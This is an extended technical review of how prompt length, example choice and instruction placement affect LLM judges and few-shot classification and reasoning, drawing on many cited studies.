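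A likely reason is that the judge writes its verdicts one after another, so its reasons for the first criterion are in the context when it judges the second. Measurements inside Qwen3-14B support this, showing considerable attention to earlier reasons while the model wrote later ones. Training the models to reproduce their own separate verdicts in joint calls reduced the problem. On scientific questions, agreement between Qwen3-8B's joint and separate verdicts rose from 77.4% to 91.4%.

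But before this training, the joint verdicts of Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B agreed with GPT-4.1's more often than their separate verdicts did. For Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, the separate verdicts agreed slightly more often. GPT-4.1 is only another model, so agreement with it doesn't establish which verdicts were right. Seeing related criteria together may sometimes help a weaker judge, for example by clarifying the difference between an incomplete answer and a refusal.

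Separate calls also can't correct a model's misunderstanding of a criterion. Rao and Callison-Burch compared LLM judges with Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities without writing reasons. When Jev was confidently wrong, LLM judges that took one criterion at a time gave the same wrong verdict 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. The overall result was similar when the judges assessed whole rubrics at once.

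Joint judging seems to do the most damage on long cases. For these, a developer can make separate calls cheaper by putting the case first in the prompt and the criterion last, so that all the calls about one case share the same opening and can reuse it from the cache. Checking a 49,400-token transcript against ten criteria in separate calls to Claude Sonnet 5.5 costs about 99 cents for the transcript alone at full price. Caching the transcript reduces this to about 17 cents, compared with 10 cents for a single joint call. The examples then have to come after the transcript, where different cases can't share them in the cache, so this order saves money only when the case is longer than the examples.

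## How a judge loses its instructions in a long prompt

Zhang and colleagues noticed that their judge sometimes ignored the description of a criterion, and they blamed the very long context that too many examples create. They call this forgetting, a word that can mean four different things:

- The prompt is longer than the context window, and the software cuts off part of it. If it cuts the beginning, the model never receives the instructions.
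- The instruction is in the prompt, but the judge doesn't apply it. This is instruction loss.
- The examples contradict the instruction, and the judge follows the examples. A prompt might forbid external links but still contain an old example in which an answer with a link passed.
- Training on new data changes the model's weights and damages skills it had before. This is catastrophic forgetting, which Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, distinguish from competition between items in one prompt. Prompting can't cause it, because it leaves the weights alone.

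A developer can tell the first three apart with a few test calls. If the judge can't quote the instruction when asked, the software may have cut it off. If the judge quotes the instruction correctly but still breaks it, the developer can remove the examples and try again. If the judge then follows the instruction, the problem was either particular examples or the amount of text. The developer can test this by putting back the same number of examples, all consistent with the instruction. If the judge still follows the instruction, particular examples in the original set misled it.

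Zhang and colleagues chose the version of GPT-4 based on the prompt length, so their instructions were probably still in the prompt when the judge failed to follow them.

### Attention and its dilution

The usual explanation for instruction loss starts with attention, the mechanism by which a language model uses earlier text. Before the model writes a token, each attention head scores every earlier token for relevance. A function called softmax turns these scores into weights, and the head passes on a mix of the tokens' content in those proportions. The weights always add up to 1, so a longer prompt divides the same total among more tokens.

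Suppose one important token scores d points higher than each of the other n − 1 tokens, which all have the same score. Its weight is

e^d / (e^d + n − 1)

With d = 6, e^d is about 403, so the token counts as much as 403 of its rivals. Among 1,000 tokens it gets a weight of 403 / (403 + 999), or 0.29. Among 32,000 tokens it gets only 0.012. This is called attention dilution. A larger lead changes the result a great deal:

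| Lead over the other tokens (d) | 1,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens | 1,000,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.29 | 0.012 | 0.0004 |
| 10 | 0.96 | 0.41 | 0.02 |
| 14.8 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.73 |

Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) prove in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* that dilution is unavoidable if the scores stay within a fixed range, because every weight must eventually shrink in proportion to 1/n. They also measured the gap between each head's highest and lowest score in two small Gemma models reading about 4,000 tokens of code. The gap averaged 5.69 in one model and 5.82 in the other, but the largest gaps were 14.78 and 32.74. A lead of 6 is therefore reasonable for an average head, while the sharpest heads could pick out one token among tens of thousands.

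There are other reasons to treat the formula as only an illustration. Competing words don't all get the same score, and most words in a prompt are irrelevant to any given step. According to *AdaRoPE* (2026), attention heads also differ in how much sharpening they need as the text grows. *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (2023) points out that dilution need not change a layer's output, since the model rescales its signals between layers and can strengthen a faint one.

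Model designers can also counteract dilution. When a prompt grows from 1,000 to 32,000 tokens, a token keeps the same weight only if its score's lead over the others grows by the natural logarithm of 32, or about 3.5 points. One method therefore multiplies all scores by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the prompt's length. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) attributes failed searches through a million tokens to dilution and describes this method as a remedy. But *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures* (2026) reports that one type of model kept its attention stable on longer texts and still retrieved information badly, so dilution can't be the whole explanation.

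A judge's instructions sit at the front of the prompt and stay the same length as the prompt grows. *LaPA²* (2025) shows that if all tokens score equally on average, a block like this gets a share of attention equal to its share of the text. Instructions of 500 tokens would get 29% of the attention in a zero-shot prompt of 1,700 tokens, but 1.6% in a prompt of 31,700 tokens with fifty examples. A trained model gives the instructions more attention than this because it doesn't score all tokens equally.

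### Position

The position of text in a prompt also affects how well a model uses it. *Lost in the Middle* (2023), the best-known evidence, found that models did worst when the information they needed was in the middle of a long prompt. *FocuSFT* (2026) describes the corresponding pattern in attention, which is high at the beginning and end of the text even when the words there are irrelevant. Part of the attention at the beginning is wasted, because heads with nothing relevant to attend to tend to put their attention on the first few tokens. After ordinary fine-tuning, one model put only 13.5% of its attention on the content of the context, and a different training method raised this to 41.4%.

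The examples are usually in the middle of a judge prompt. If position were the main problem, the judge should overlook some examples before it overlooks the instructions. TALEC's judge had trouble with the instructions, so something other than position was probably involved.

### Length or competition?

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tested whether length itself harms performance. They took short problems in mathematics, coding and general knowledge, inserted thousands of tokens between the facts and the question, and checked whether the model could still recite the original problem word for word. With up to 30,000 tokens of essays in between, Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems perfectly, but its accuracy on them fell by 24.2%, so it could evidently find the text without using it well.

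The filler might have distracted the models, so Du and colleagues replaced the essays with blank spaces. With 30,000 spaces, accuracy on the general-knowledge problems still fell by 1.0 point for GPT-4o, 3.9 for Gemini 2.0 and 67.6 for a Claude model. On the mathematics problems, Gemini improved by 6.2 points. They then hid the filler from two open models, so that it only increased the distance between the facts and the question. Llama still lost 21.1 points on the general-knowledge problems.

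Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, disputes that this shows an effect of length. The task was to recall a four-digit code from one sentence, such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", surrounded by other text. Liu kept the prompt length and the sentence's position the same and changed only the surrounding text. With 32,000 tokens of random numbers, random words or a repeated sentence, Qwen2.5-1.5B gave the right code 96% to 99% of the time. With 8,000 to 32,000 tokens of similar sentences about other codes, it did so 11% to 21% of the time.

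Most of the damage came from sentences that gave a different code for the same river. In prompts of about 2,000 tokens, the probability of the right code stayed at 97% of its original level when there were no contradictions, but fell to about 25% with one contradiction and 3% with six or more. These percentages are converted from the average losses that Liu reports on a logarithmic scale. Sentences with the same format but a different subject made almost no difference at that length.

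Liu also repeated the experiment with hidden filler. Qwen's accuracy fell to about 50%, although the same filler did not lower accuracy when it was visible to the model. Hidden filler isn't a fair test of length because it leaves a long gap in the token numbering, which models never encounter in training. Blank spaces may not be a fair test either. On general-knowledge questions, Qwen scored 59.1% without filler, 57.5% with about 4,000 tokens of neutral text and 36.0% with the same amount of blank space.

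The attention left on the right sentence predicted failure far better than length. It explained 35% to 58% of the variation in losses across five models, compared with 2% to 8% for the logarithm of the length. In Qwen, dilution did little harm until that attention fell to about 0.35, and then performance dropped steeply. This could explain why a judge seems to work well as examples are added and then suddenly fails. But Liu didn't manipulate attention directly, and the main experiment only used models with at most 3 billion parameters.

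If the same holds for judges, one example that contradicts the instructions may do much more harm than fifty that agree with them. The result may not carry over, though, because Liu's task was to recall a number and a judge has to apply a rule. A direct test would compare the effect of adding one contradictory example to a long judge prompt with the effect of adding several thousand tokens of consistent examples.

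### Old values that won't go away

Contradictions can also build up when information changes. In *Unable to Forget*, Wang and Sun (2025) gave models a stream of updates to 46 categories, like a hospital log that repeatedly records the same patient's blood pressure. The models had to report the latest value in each category. Accuracy fell steadily with each doubling of the number of updates, and most wrong answers were earlier values. Accuracy also fell when the number of competing values grew but the prompt's length stayed the same. Telling the models to ignore the old values hardly helped.

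Chattaraj and Raj ran a similar test on 39 models, asking for either the first or the latest value in a category. With 3 values per category, average accuracy was about 94% for both questions. With 300 values, it was 25% for the first value and 3% for the latest. All 39 models did better on the first value over the whole range. Larger models were better at recalling the first value but not the latest. The size of the context window made no difference.

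The newest models in this test were from 2025, and some did much better than the average. Claude 4.5 Opus scored 178.4 out of 188 for first values and 170.3 for latest ones, while the reasoning model o1 scored 186.4 and 22.0. Resistance to outdated information therefore depends heavily on the model, and a developer can't infer it from the model's other abilities.

Judge prompts can collect outdated rules in the same way. A company that changes its refusal policy may add a correction at the end of the prompt but leave the old rule at the beginning, along with examples graded under it. On this evidence, deleting the old rule and regrading the examples is safer than telling the judge to disregard them.

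### More guidance for current judges

These experiments used simple artificial tasks. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on real reports, surveys and stories averaging about 9,250 tokens. The judges received a scoring rubric, reference material, both or neither. If extra text in the prompt were harmless, judges given both should do at least as well as judges given only one.

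Judges given both a rubric and references often did no better than judges given only one. GPT-5.2's average accuracy was 52.5% with a rubric, 47.9% with references and 45.5% with both. Qwen3-Max scored 67.4% with references alone and 62.5% with both. However, one of the six measures in these averages, which required judges to rank scientific surveys by their structure, accounts for the whole decline in both models. GPT-5.2's accuracy on that measure was 71.5% with the rubric but 15.5% with both. Averaged over the other five measures, both models did slightly better with both than with either one. GPT-4o-mini gained from the combination even with all six measures included.

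The extra guidance therefore did serious harm on one task and little or none elsewhere. Prompt length alone can't explain the difference, because the other tasks also had long prompts. Perhaps the references drew the judge's attention from structure to content, but Chen and colleagues' averages can't show this.

### TALEC's restated criteria

Zhang and colleagues give one example of forgetting. Some of their writing tasks had a word limit, which ordinary code checked. The prompt therefore told the judge to disregard the limit, but the judge kept taking it into account.

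Their remedy was to have the judge restate the criterion before each verdict. For the refusal label, for example, its reasons open with a sentence saying that the answer must not refuse or evade the question. The examples all open this way, so the judge copies the habit. The table compares the Spearman correlation with human scores with and without restating:

| Task | Without, test | With, test | Without, eval | With, eval |
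|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title generation | 0.6815 | 0.9006 | 0.6618 | 0.9207 |
| Knowledge questions | 0.4823 | 0.5063 | 0.4911 | 0.4945 |
| Search questions | 0.8380 | 0.8487 | 0.8208 | 0.8263 |
| Sentiment analysis | 0.9658 | 0.9693 | 0.9553 | 0.9579 |

The correlation rose greatly for titles but by less than 0.03 for everything else. Title prompts were probably among the longest, because each example has to include an article. This fits the idea that the judge stopped following its instructions in long prompts. But titles also had the most complicated requirements, so restating them might help most with titles even in a short prompt.

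The judge's errors give a better idea of what changed. The counts below follow from the published accuracy, precision and recall for the 231 test titles:

| Label | False alarms, without → with | Missed faults, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Not meeting the requirements | 8 → 2 | 24 → 9 |
| Garbled text | 8 → 1 | 0 → 1 |
| Unclear subject | 11 → 1 | 7 → 9 |
| Incorrect content | 5 → 5 | 19 → 23 |
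| The other four labels | 9 → 2 | 4 → 4 |

A judge that wrongly penalises word counts should raise false alarms for "not meeting the requirements". There were only 8 of these before restating, which removed 6. The other 15 corrections on this label were real faults that the judge had missed. Some word-count mistakes could be hidden, since a title that broke another requirement would still get the right verdict. Even so, word-count mistakes can't explain why false alarms for garbled text and unclear subjects almost disappeared.

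Restating the criterion seems to have made the judge more careful about reporting faults in general. The earlier false alarms may have come from forgotten definitions or from a reasoning format that settles the verdict in the first few words. A neutral sentence about the criterion delays the verdict whether or not the judge had forgotten anything.

The prompts being compared may also have differed in more than whether they restated the criteria. Zhang and colleagues describe the examples without restated criteria as "more informal", yet in their format test they present the same results as those of the uniform format. If the first description is right, the informality may account for part of the difference. Format alone had already made a large difference to the result for titles.

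Zhang and colleagues could have separated forgetting from format by also testing restating in a short prompt. If it helped just as much there, length wouldn't be the cause. Du and colleagues made a similar comparison for a related remedy, in which the model first recites the relevant facts and then solves the problem in a new, short prompt. On mathematics problems with 26,250 tokens of filler, this raised Mistral-7B's accuracy from 35.5% to 66.7%. Without filler, it still raised accuracy from 70.6% to 76.2%. Most of the gain in the long prompt therefore came from overcoming its length, but not all of it. TALEC has no such comparison, and a better reasoning format would explain its error counts at least as well as forgetting would.

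A conflict within the prompt may explain the judge's failure to ignore word limits more simply than the prompt's length does. The instructions told the judge to disregard the limit, but the case listed it among the writer's requirements, so the judge read it again just before deciding whether the title met those requirements. Removing the limit from the case would probably work better than adding another reminder to ignore it.

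### Judges that ignore instructions in short prompts

Judges can ignore an instruction in a short prompt too. In *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) had 13 models classify requests as safe or unsafe according to a written policy. In one experiment, the requests contained slang or events from after July 2024, which many of the models wouldn't know from training. Adding a short explanation of the unfamiliar term raised F1 by 0.06 on average, while adding an explanation from a different request barely changed most judges' scores.

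This is only partly reassuring about stray text in a judge prompt. The irrelevant explanations were a few sentences long, so the result may not hold for tens of thousands of tokens. They also didn't contradict the policy or look like graded cases. The result fits Liu's finding that unrelated text does little harm.

Alloula and colleagues then changed the policy. Under one new version, every mention of self-harm was safe and all sexual content was unsafe. Under another, any mention of a sensitive topic was unsafe, even a request for neutral information. To follow the new policies, the judges should have changed more than 15% of their verdicts on a set of requests in four languages, but they changed about 5%. Removing the original policy had made almost no difference to their accuracy, so they had probably been relying on what they learned in training.

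The judges could apply an unusual policy when it didn't clash with their training. Most of them classified more than 95% of texts correctly when told that only texts mentioning ball sports were unsafe. The judges also became more than twice as responsive to the changed policies when the prompt asked for "category 1" or "category 2" instead of "safe" or "unsafe". This change in labels improved accuracy in eight of ten comparisons but reduced it from 68.4% to 49.4% in another.

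A TALEC label such as "refusal" also has an ordinary meaning, which may differ from the house rule. When a judge doesn't follow such a rule, a developer should first try the same instruction in a short prompt without examples. If the judge still doesn't follow it, shortening the examples won't help. A neutral label might help, but the developer would need to check the judge's results with it against human verdicts.

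### Comparing the remedies

Restating the criterion before the verdict has the most direct evidence, because Zhang and colleagues tested it on a judge. It adds one sentence of output to each verdict. The correlation rose a lot on only one task, but it didn't fall on any of the others.

Du and colleagues' method goes further, because the second prompt contains only the recited text. A judge could copy out the relevant rule and the closest examples, then judge the case in a new call that contains only the case and the copied text. With this method, GPT-4o gained up to 4 points on questions about long documents. The method needs an extra call, and it fails if the first call leaves out the relevant rule.

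Another option is to place the instructions after the examples, closer to the verdict. But the model then processes the examples without access to the instructions, since each token can draw only on what comes before it. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2025) offers indirect evidence that this matters. In its multiple-choice tests, repeating the whole prompt helped more when the options came before the question than when they came after it, presumably because the second copy of the options could draw on the question in the first copy.

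Keeping the instructions at the front and adding a short reminder at the end avoids that drawback. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Large Language Models on Mental Illnesses* (2024), the last line of a prompt repeated the allowed labels. Several Mistral-based models improved by more than 10%, most others by 1% to 2%, and two models got worse. *Asking Again and Again* (2024) found that repeating a question in the prompt made no difference on three sets of questions about texts. Both papers tested older models, and neither used prompts with many graded examples.

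There is stronger evidence for repeating the entire prompt. Leviathan and colleagues tested this on seven models and several benchmarks. When the models were told to answer without reasoning, repetition significantly improved results in 47 of 70 comparisons and never made them significantly worse. Adding full stops until the prompt was equally long had no such effect, so the improvement came from the repeated content. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, repetition helped in 5 of 28 comparisons, hurt in 1 and made no significant difference in 22. The researchers note that reasoning models often begin by repeating parts of the question themselves. A judge that writes its reasons first, like TALEC's, therefore has less to gain from repetition.

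Repeating a prompt with many examples is also expensive, because the second copy comes after the case and can't be cached. At Claude Sonnet 5.5's prices, repeating a prompt of 31,700 tokens for 10,000 cases would add $634 to a bill of about $75. Repeating only the 500 tokens of instructions after the case would add $10.

Shortening the examples has the weakest direct support. Cutting fifty examples from 600 to 300 tokens each would reduce the prompt from 31,700 to 16,700 tokens, but in the formula with a lead of 6, the weight of an important token would rise only from 0.013 to 0.024. Liu's results suggest that which examples stay in the prompt matters more than how long they are. A developer who has to cut something would do better to start with examples graded under an old rule and examples that contradict one another. Trimming a long but consistent example saves money but can remove the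 detail that explains the verdict.

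## When more examples help or hurt in classification and reasoning

After removing the bad examples, a developer has to choose how many good ones to keep. The effect of that choice is easiest to study on tasks with known answers, because researchers can run the same test cases with 0, 5, 20 and 100 examples and plot the accuracy without having to decide whether the model or the human was right.

Performance often rises as examples are added to a prompt, then falls once there are more than the best number. *The Few-shot Dilemma* (Tang, Tuncel and colleagues, 2025) calls this fall over-prompting.

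### Sorting software requirements

Seven models classified sentences from software specifications as functional or non-functional requirements. A functional requirement describes what a program must do ("The system shall email a receipt after each payment"), and a non-functional one describes how well it must do it ("The page shall load within two seconds"). In further tests, the models sorted sentences into up to 12 finer classes, such as security and performance.

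Each prompt contained between 0 and 160 examples, which a program chose in one of three ways:

- **Random sampling** ignores the sentence that the model has to classify.
- **Semantic embedding** uses a neural network to turn each sentence into a list of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. The program picks the examples closest to the new sentence.
- **TF-IDF** compares words instead of meanings. In its usual form, a word's weight is the number of times it occurs in the sentence, multiplied by log(N/n), where N is the number of sentences in the collection and n is the number that contain the word. If 5 of 500 sentences contain "password", each occurrence counts for log(100), or 4.6. If 400 contain "system", each occurrence counts for only 0.22. Sentences that share rare words therefore come out as similar.

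Six of the seven models did best with TF-IDF. On PURE, the larger of the two datasets, more examples affected the models differently:

| Model | Performance as the number of examples grew |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo, LLaMA-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-4B | Peaked at about 5 to 20, then declined slowly |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Levelled off |
| Mistral-7B | Kept improving |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | Got worse from the start |

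On the smaller PROMISE dataset, LLaMA-3.2-3B performed poorly with more than 20 examples, either labeling every requirement as functional or seemingly guessing. With the finer classes, both LLaMA models and Gemma declined sharply, the two GPT models maintained their performance, and DeepSeek-V3 improved noticeably between 120 and 160 examples.

Each curve comes from a single split of the data, with a fifth of the sentences kept for testing. For PROMISE that is only about 120 sentences, so an accuracy of 90% has a standard error of 2.7 points. PURE has about 1,200 test sentences and a standard error of 0.9 points, which makes its slow declines easier to believe.

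The design also doesn't separate the effect of the number of examples from the effect of their relevance. TF-IDF adds the closest matches to the prompt first, so the hundredth example is less relevant than the fifth, and the decline may partly come from this drop in relevance. Random sampling avoids this problem because the hundredth random example is on average as relevant as the first.

### Where other curves turn

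*Iterative In-Context Learning to Enhance LLMs Abstract Reasoning* (Fioravanti, Zavatteri and colleagues, 2026) changed the rules of arithmetic so that addition came before multiplication, which makes 3 + 2 × 4 equal 20 instead of 11. Accuracy levelled off at around ten examples and mostly declined beyond 50. The figure of 50 is rough because the paper plots only a few of the accuracy curves.

In other studies, performance began to fall only with many more examples. In *AdapShot* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B peaked at 256 examples on one task, and on another, Llama-3.1-8B fell from 76% with 256 examples to 73% with 512. In *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025), performance dropped sharply only after 900 examples.

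Krazius, Schlippe and Libbrecht (2026), in *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4o-mini 100, 200 or 300 fixed examples on six tasks with 200 test cases each. They also tried retrieving the five most similar examples for each case. These are the accuracies in percent:

| Task | No examples | 100 | 200 | 300 | 5 retrieved from 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
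| Elementary mathematics | 54.5 | 62.5 | 60.5 | 58.5 | 66.0 |
| Logical fallacies | 78.0 | 81.5 | 85.0 | 80.0 | 85.5 |
| Following directions | 66.5 | 69.5 | 69.5 | 71.5 | 66.0 |
| Yes-or-no questions about a passage | 90.0 | 88.5 | 88.5 | 88.0 | 87.5 |
| Social situations | 77.5 | 78.0 | 77.0 | 78.0 | 78.5 |
| Checking facts | 80.5 | 81.5 | 86.5 | 85.5 | 86.5 |
| Average | 74.5 | 76.9 | 77.8 | 76.9 | 78.3 |

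Over all 1,200 cases, prompts with 200 examples gave 40 more correct answers than prompts with none, and 11 more than prompts with 300. That drop of 11 is weak evidence of over-prompting. Krazius and colleagues tested only whether the best result on each task differed reliably from the second best, and it never did. They didn't test whether examples beat the zero-shot prompt.

The more useful result is that five retrieved examples did as well as 200 fixed ones, at a small fraction of the length. The study didn't test five fixed examples, though, so we can't tell whether retrieval mattered or any five would have been enough.

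Examples didn't help with questions about a passage. The passage already contains the answer, so examples that use other passages and answers add little.

### When hundreds of examples help

Researchers began to argue for very large sets of examples in 2024, when context windows had grown enough to hold them. In *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026) credit Agarwal and colleagues (2024) and Bertsch and colleagues (2025) with showing that dozens to hundreds of examples can compete with retraining the model. Bertsch and colleagues found that performance kept improving into the hundreds of examples on tasks with many possible labels.

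Chung and colleagues repeated this kind of test and found that accuracy on classification still rose steadily as they added examples. On mathematics and detective stories, where each example included a worked solution, the same models became unstable and often got worse. This happened even with Llama 3.3, which has 70 billion parameters.

The number of labels can explain part of the difference. BANKING77, one of the classification tasks, sorts bank customers' questions into 77 categories. Sixteen examples leave at least 61 categories without an example, so another hundred can still cover new ones. With only two labels, such as functional and non-functional requirements, two examples are enough to cover both.

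The length of each example matters too. A worked geometry solution was about 30 times as long as a BANKING77 example, so 128 banking examples take up about as much space as four geometry solutions. Studies that count only the number of examples can therefore be comparing prompts of very different lengths.

On the BANKING77 classification task, the most similar examples gave better results than the least similar ones, since two questions that sound alike usually belong in the same category. The most similar examples did worse than the least similar ones or an unselected set on the reasoning tasks, since two geometry problems, for example, can look alike but need different methods.

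A model also gains less from examples of a task it already knows. *Distilling Many-Shot In-Context Learning into a Cheat Sheet* reports that the model did worse with 250 to 400 examples than with eight on three standard sets of mathematics and science questions, partly because it made more formatting mistakes. The paper recommends large sets of examples for adapting a model to a specific task, not for general skills it learned in training.

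Models have more to learn from examples when a rule is unfamiliar. In *MatheMagic* (2025), models had to work out altered rules of mathematics from examples alone. They scored around 20% without examples, and GPT-5 kept improving until it had about 32 examples. Two very small models never learned the rules.

Tang and colleagues found similar evidence. After they relabelled PROMISE to match the current international standard for software quality, all seven models performed best with fewer examples than before. They suggest that the new classes were closer to what the models had learned in training. But the relabelling also reduced the number of classes from 12 to 9, and fewer classes need fewer examples.

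Model size is a less reliable guide to whether more examples will help. In *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models*, a 14-billion-parameter model held up better than a 7-billion-parameter one. The smallest LLaMA did worst on software requirements, but in the same study Mistral-7B kept improving long after GPT-4o had begun to decline.

### Reasoning models

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer, and early reports suggested that examples hurt their performance. According to *From Harm to Help*, DeepSeek tested its R1 model without examples because it worried that the usual few-shot prompts would lower the scores.

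*From Harm to Help* tested whether better examples would solve the problem. For each question, a program retrieved the most similar solved problems, with reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. All five models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, did worse with these examples than without them. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, accuracy fell by roughly 6 to 16% with one example and by up to 35% with three. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, three examples lowered accuracy by 4 to 8%.

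The program always chose the most similar problems as examples, which limits how far these results generalize. In Chung and colleagues' tests, that was the worst way to choose examples for reasoning tasks. The models in *From Harm to Help* recovered some of the loss when they reasoned with an example in the prompt and then wrote the final answer without it.

Newer results vary widely. In *Absurd World* (2026), models solved simple puzzles about a world with altered rules. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), GPT-5 predicted which of two research ideas would turn out better. In one test from *TextReasoningBench* (2026), GPT-5.2 sorted news by topic. The algebra results below come from Fioravanti and colleagues, who used ten randomly chosen examples.

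| Model and task | No examples | With examples |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528, altered-world puzzles | 100% | 88% to 98% |
| GPT-5 with high reasoning effort, research ideas | 61.1% | 60.4% |
| GPT-5.2, news topics (F1) | 86.7% | 88.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, harder algebra | 46.5% | 67.5% |
| DeepSeek's reasoning model, harder algebra | 36.0% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek's reasoning model, easiest algebra | 95.5% | 80.5% |

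The gains were large where the models often failed and the examples showed them how an unfamiliar rule works. Performance fell on the puzzles and the easiest algebra, which the models already got almost entirely right.

The choice of examples also mattered. Fioravanti and colleagues gave the model practice problems and used the ones it got wrong, with corrected solutions, as examples. On the easiest algebra, DeepSeek's model scored 94% to 96% with ten of these examples, about the same as with none. On the harder set, ten easy problems that the model had got wrong raised its accuracy to 61%, compared with 48.5% for random harder examples. DeepSeek's model ran only once on each set of 200 expressions, but Gemini showed the same advantage on the harder set over three runs.

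Chung and colleagues tested reasoning models with much larger sets of examples. When the number of examples increased from 16 to 128, Qwen3-14B's score rose from 66.2% to 73.1% on geometry, with 24% less written reasoning, but fell from 76.0% to 72.7% on detective stories. GPT-5.2's score stayed at about 76% on geometry and rose from 80.5% to 85.7% on detective stories, a gain consistent with 8 more correct answers out of 154. The tests had no zero-shot baseline, so they can't show whether 128 examples work better than none.

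The models did use the content of the worked solutions. When Chung and colleagues kept every geometry question and answer but replaced all the solutions with the first one, Qwen3-14B did slightly better with 16 examples and 2.5 points worse with 128. The evidence no longer supports a general rule against giving examples to reasoning models.

### Why performance falls

In three of the vision-language models in *In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?* (2026), the first example alone caused 86% to 100% of the total drop in performance. This timing contradicts attention dilution, the spreading of a model's attention over a longer prompt, which predicts a gradual decline as examples accumulate. Two other models had a different problem, and a single curve for all five would have hidden the difference. These two lost almost nothing at first and then declined gradually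 as more of their answers came out malformed.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers*, looked at length more directly. They gave an 8-billion-parameter Ministral model mathematics problems with worked examples, and counted how often its answer was the answer to one of the examples:

| Examples in the prompt | Average tokens | Accuracy | Answers that matched an example's |
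|---|---|---|---|
| None | not reported | 87.5% | none possible |
| Three random | 3,859 | 68.1% | 15.1% |
| One retrieved | 3,807 | 68.5% | 14.9% |
| Three retrieved | 11,112 | 26.5% | 64.3% |

With three retrieved examples, 73.5% of the model's answers were wrong, and 64.3% of its answers were the answer to one of the examples, so most of its mistakes probably came from solving the wrong problem. Length also seems to be a possible cause, because the retrieved examples were harder problems with longer solutions, and cutting them from three to one brought the prompt back to the length of the random set and restored the accuracy. But marking more clearly where the examples end might help more than shortening them.

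In a second experiment, the same researchers wrote a close paraphrase of each test problem, with the same method of solution but a different final answer. One such example raised accuracy above the zero-shot level. Repeating it helped further at first, but with enough copies accuracy fell below the zero-shot level. They conclude that length alone can lower accuracy, since every copy was a good example. But every copy also repeated an answer that was wrong for the test problem, so the experiment rules out poor examples as the cause but not the possibility that the model copied that answer.

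Neutral text of the same length is a cleaner comparison. *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems* (Ovcharov, 2026) replaced the examples with random tokens, but measured only how far this shifted the models' internal state, not how it affected accuracy. A separate test in the paper left the examples in the prompt but stopped Llama 3.3 70B from attending to them. The model then classified 121 of 204 news texts correctly, compared with 114 when it could use the examples and 119 when the prompt had none. This suggests that the examples' content did the harm, but a difference of seven texts is too small to settle it.

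Performance can drop because the examples leave out some labels, even when the number of examples seems to be the cause. In *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, Dwivedi and Soni (2026) tested Llama 3.3 70B on sorting 200 news articles into four topics. Its F1 started at 0.91, fell to 0.64 with two examples and recovered to 0.79 with five. They suggest that a few examples distract the model and that adding more corrects this. A simpler possibility is that models tend to favour the labels they have seen, and fewer than four examples can't cover all four topics, while five can.

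The program that reads the model's answers can also cause the measured score to fall as examples are added. Llama 3.3 began to answer in whole sentences when the prompt had examples, and the first program that Dwivedi and Soni used couldn't interpret 76% of its answers at five examples. The measured F1 was 0.26. A better program raised it to 0.79 on the same answers. That program still takes the first topic name it finds, so it would misread an answer that mentions business before giving sports as the topic.

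Finally, a curve can bend by chance, depending on which examples were chosen. *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* repeated every test with ten random sets of examples. The best number of examples ranged from one for Llama 3.1, on all three datasets, to 10 or 15 for Gemma 2. The published confidence intervals imply that accuracy varied between sets with a standard deviation of about 3.5 points for Mistral-7B on science questions, but only 0.2 points for Gemma 2 on an easier task. Researchers who use one set of examples for each point on the curve can't distinguish a three-point drop from the effect of an unlucky set unless they know how sensitive the model is to the choice of examples.

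Chung and colleagues shuffled the same examples five times and found that their order caused little variation in classification results, but more variation on reasoning tasks as the number of examples grew.

Each explanation needs its own test:

| Possible cause | A test that isolates it |
|---|---|
| Length | Replace the extra examples with neutral text of the same length and measure accuracy |
| Irrelevant examples | Keep the number and length fixed and change only how similar the examples are |
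| Missing or skewed labels | Keep the same balance of labels at every point on the curve |
| Copying | Count the answers that match an example's answer, with examples whose answers are all wrong for the case |
| Misread answers | Count the answers that the program can't interpret, and check a sample by hand |
| Luck | Repeat every point with several sets and several orders |

### What carries over to judging

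A judge usually chooses between two or three labels, so its prompt doesn't need hundreds of examples to cover every label. It may need more than two or three to cover a company's own rules for assigning a label. If a company accepts six kinds of refusal, six examples show one of each. In that case, the number of rules is a better starting point than the number of labels for deciding how many examples to include.

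Graded examples with reasons are closer in length to worked solutions than to one-line banking questions, so the steady gains from adding many examples in classification may not carry over to judging. Judge examples also all involve the same kind of verdict, so the model can easily confuse them with the case it is judging.

However, a judge learns more from examples of a company's house rules than from examples of school mathematics. *TextReasoningBench* offers some support for this. Four examples improved GPT-5.2's scores by about 1 to 1.6% on film reviews and news topics, but by nearly 4% on detecting sarcasm, where people's opinions differ more.

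Examples for a judge have to contain the right verdicts, because the model can't work out a house rule from examples that show the wrong one. On easy logic problems, though, a model can evidently work out the logic for itself. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026), eight examples raised Llama-3.1-8B from 71.0% to 79.7% on such problems, and it scored 80.1% when the researchers had altered all eight.

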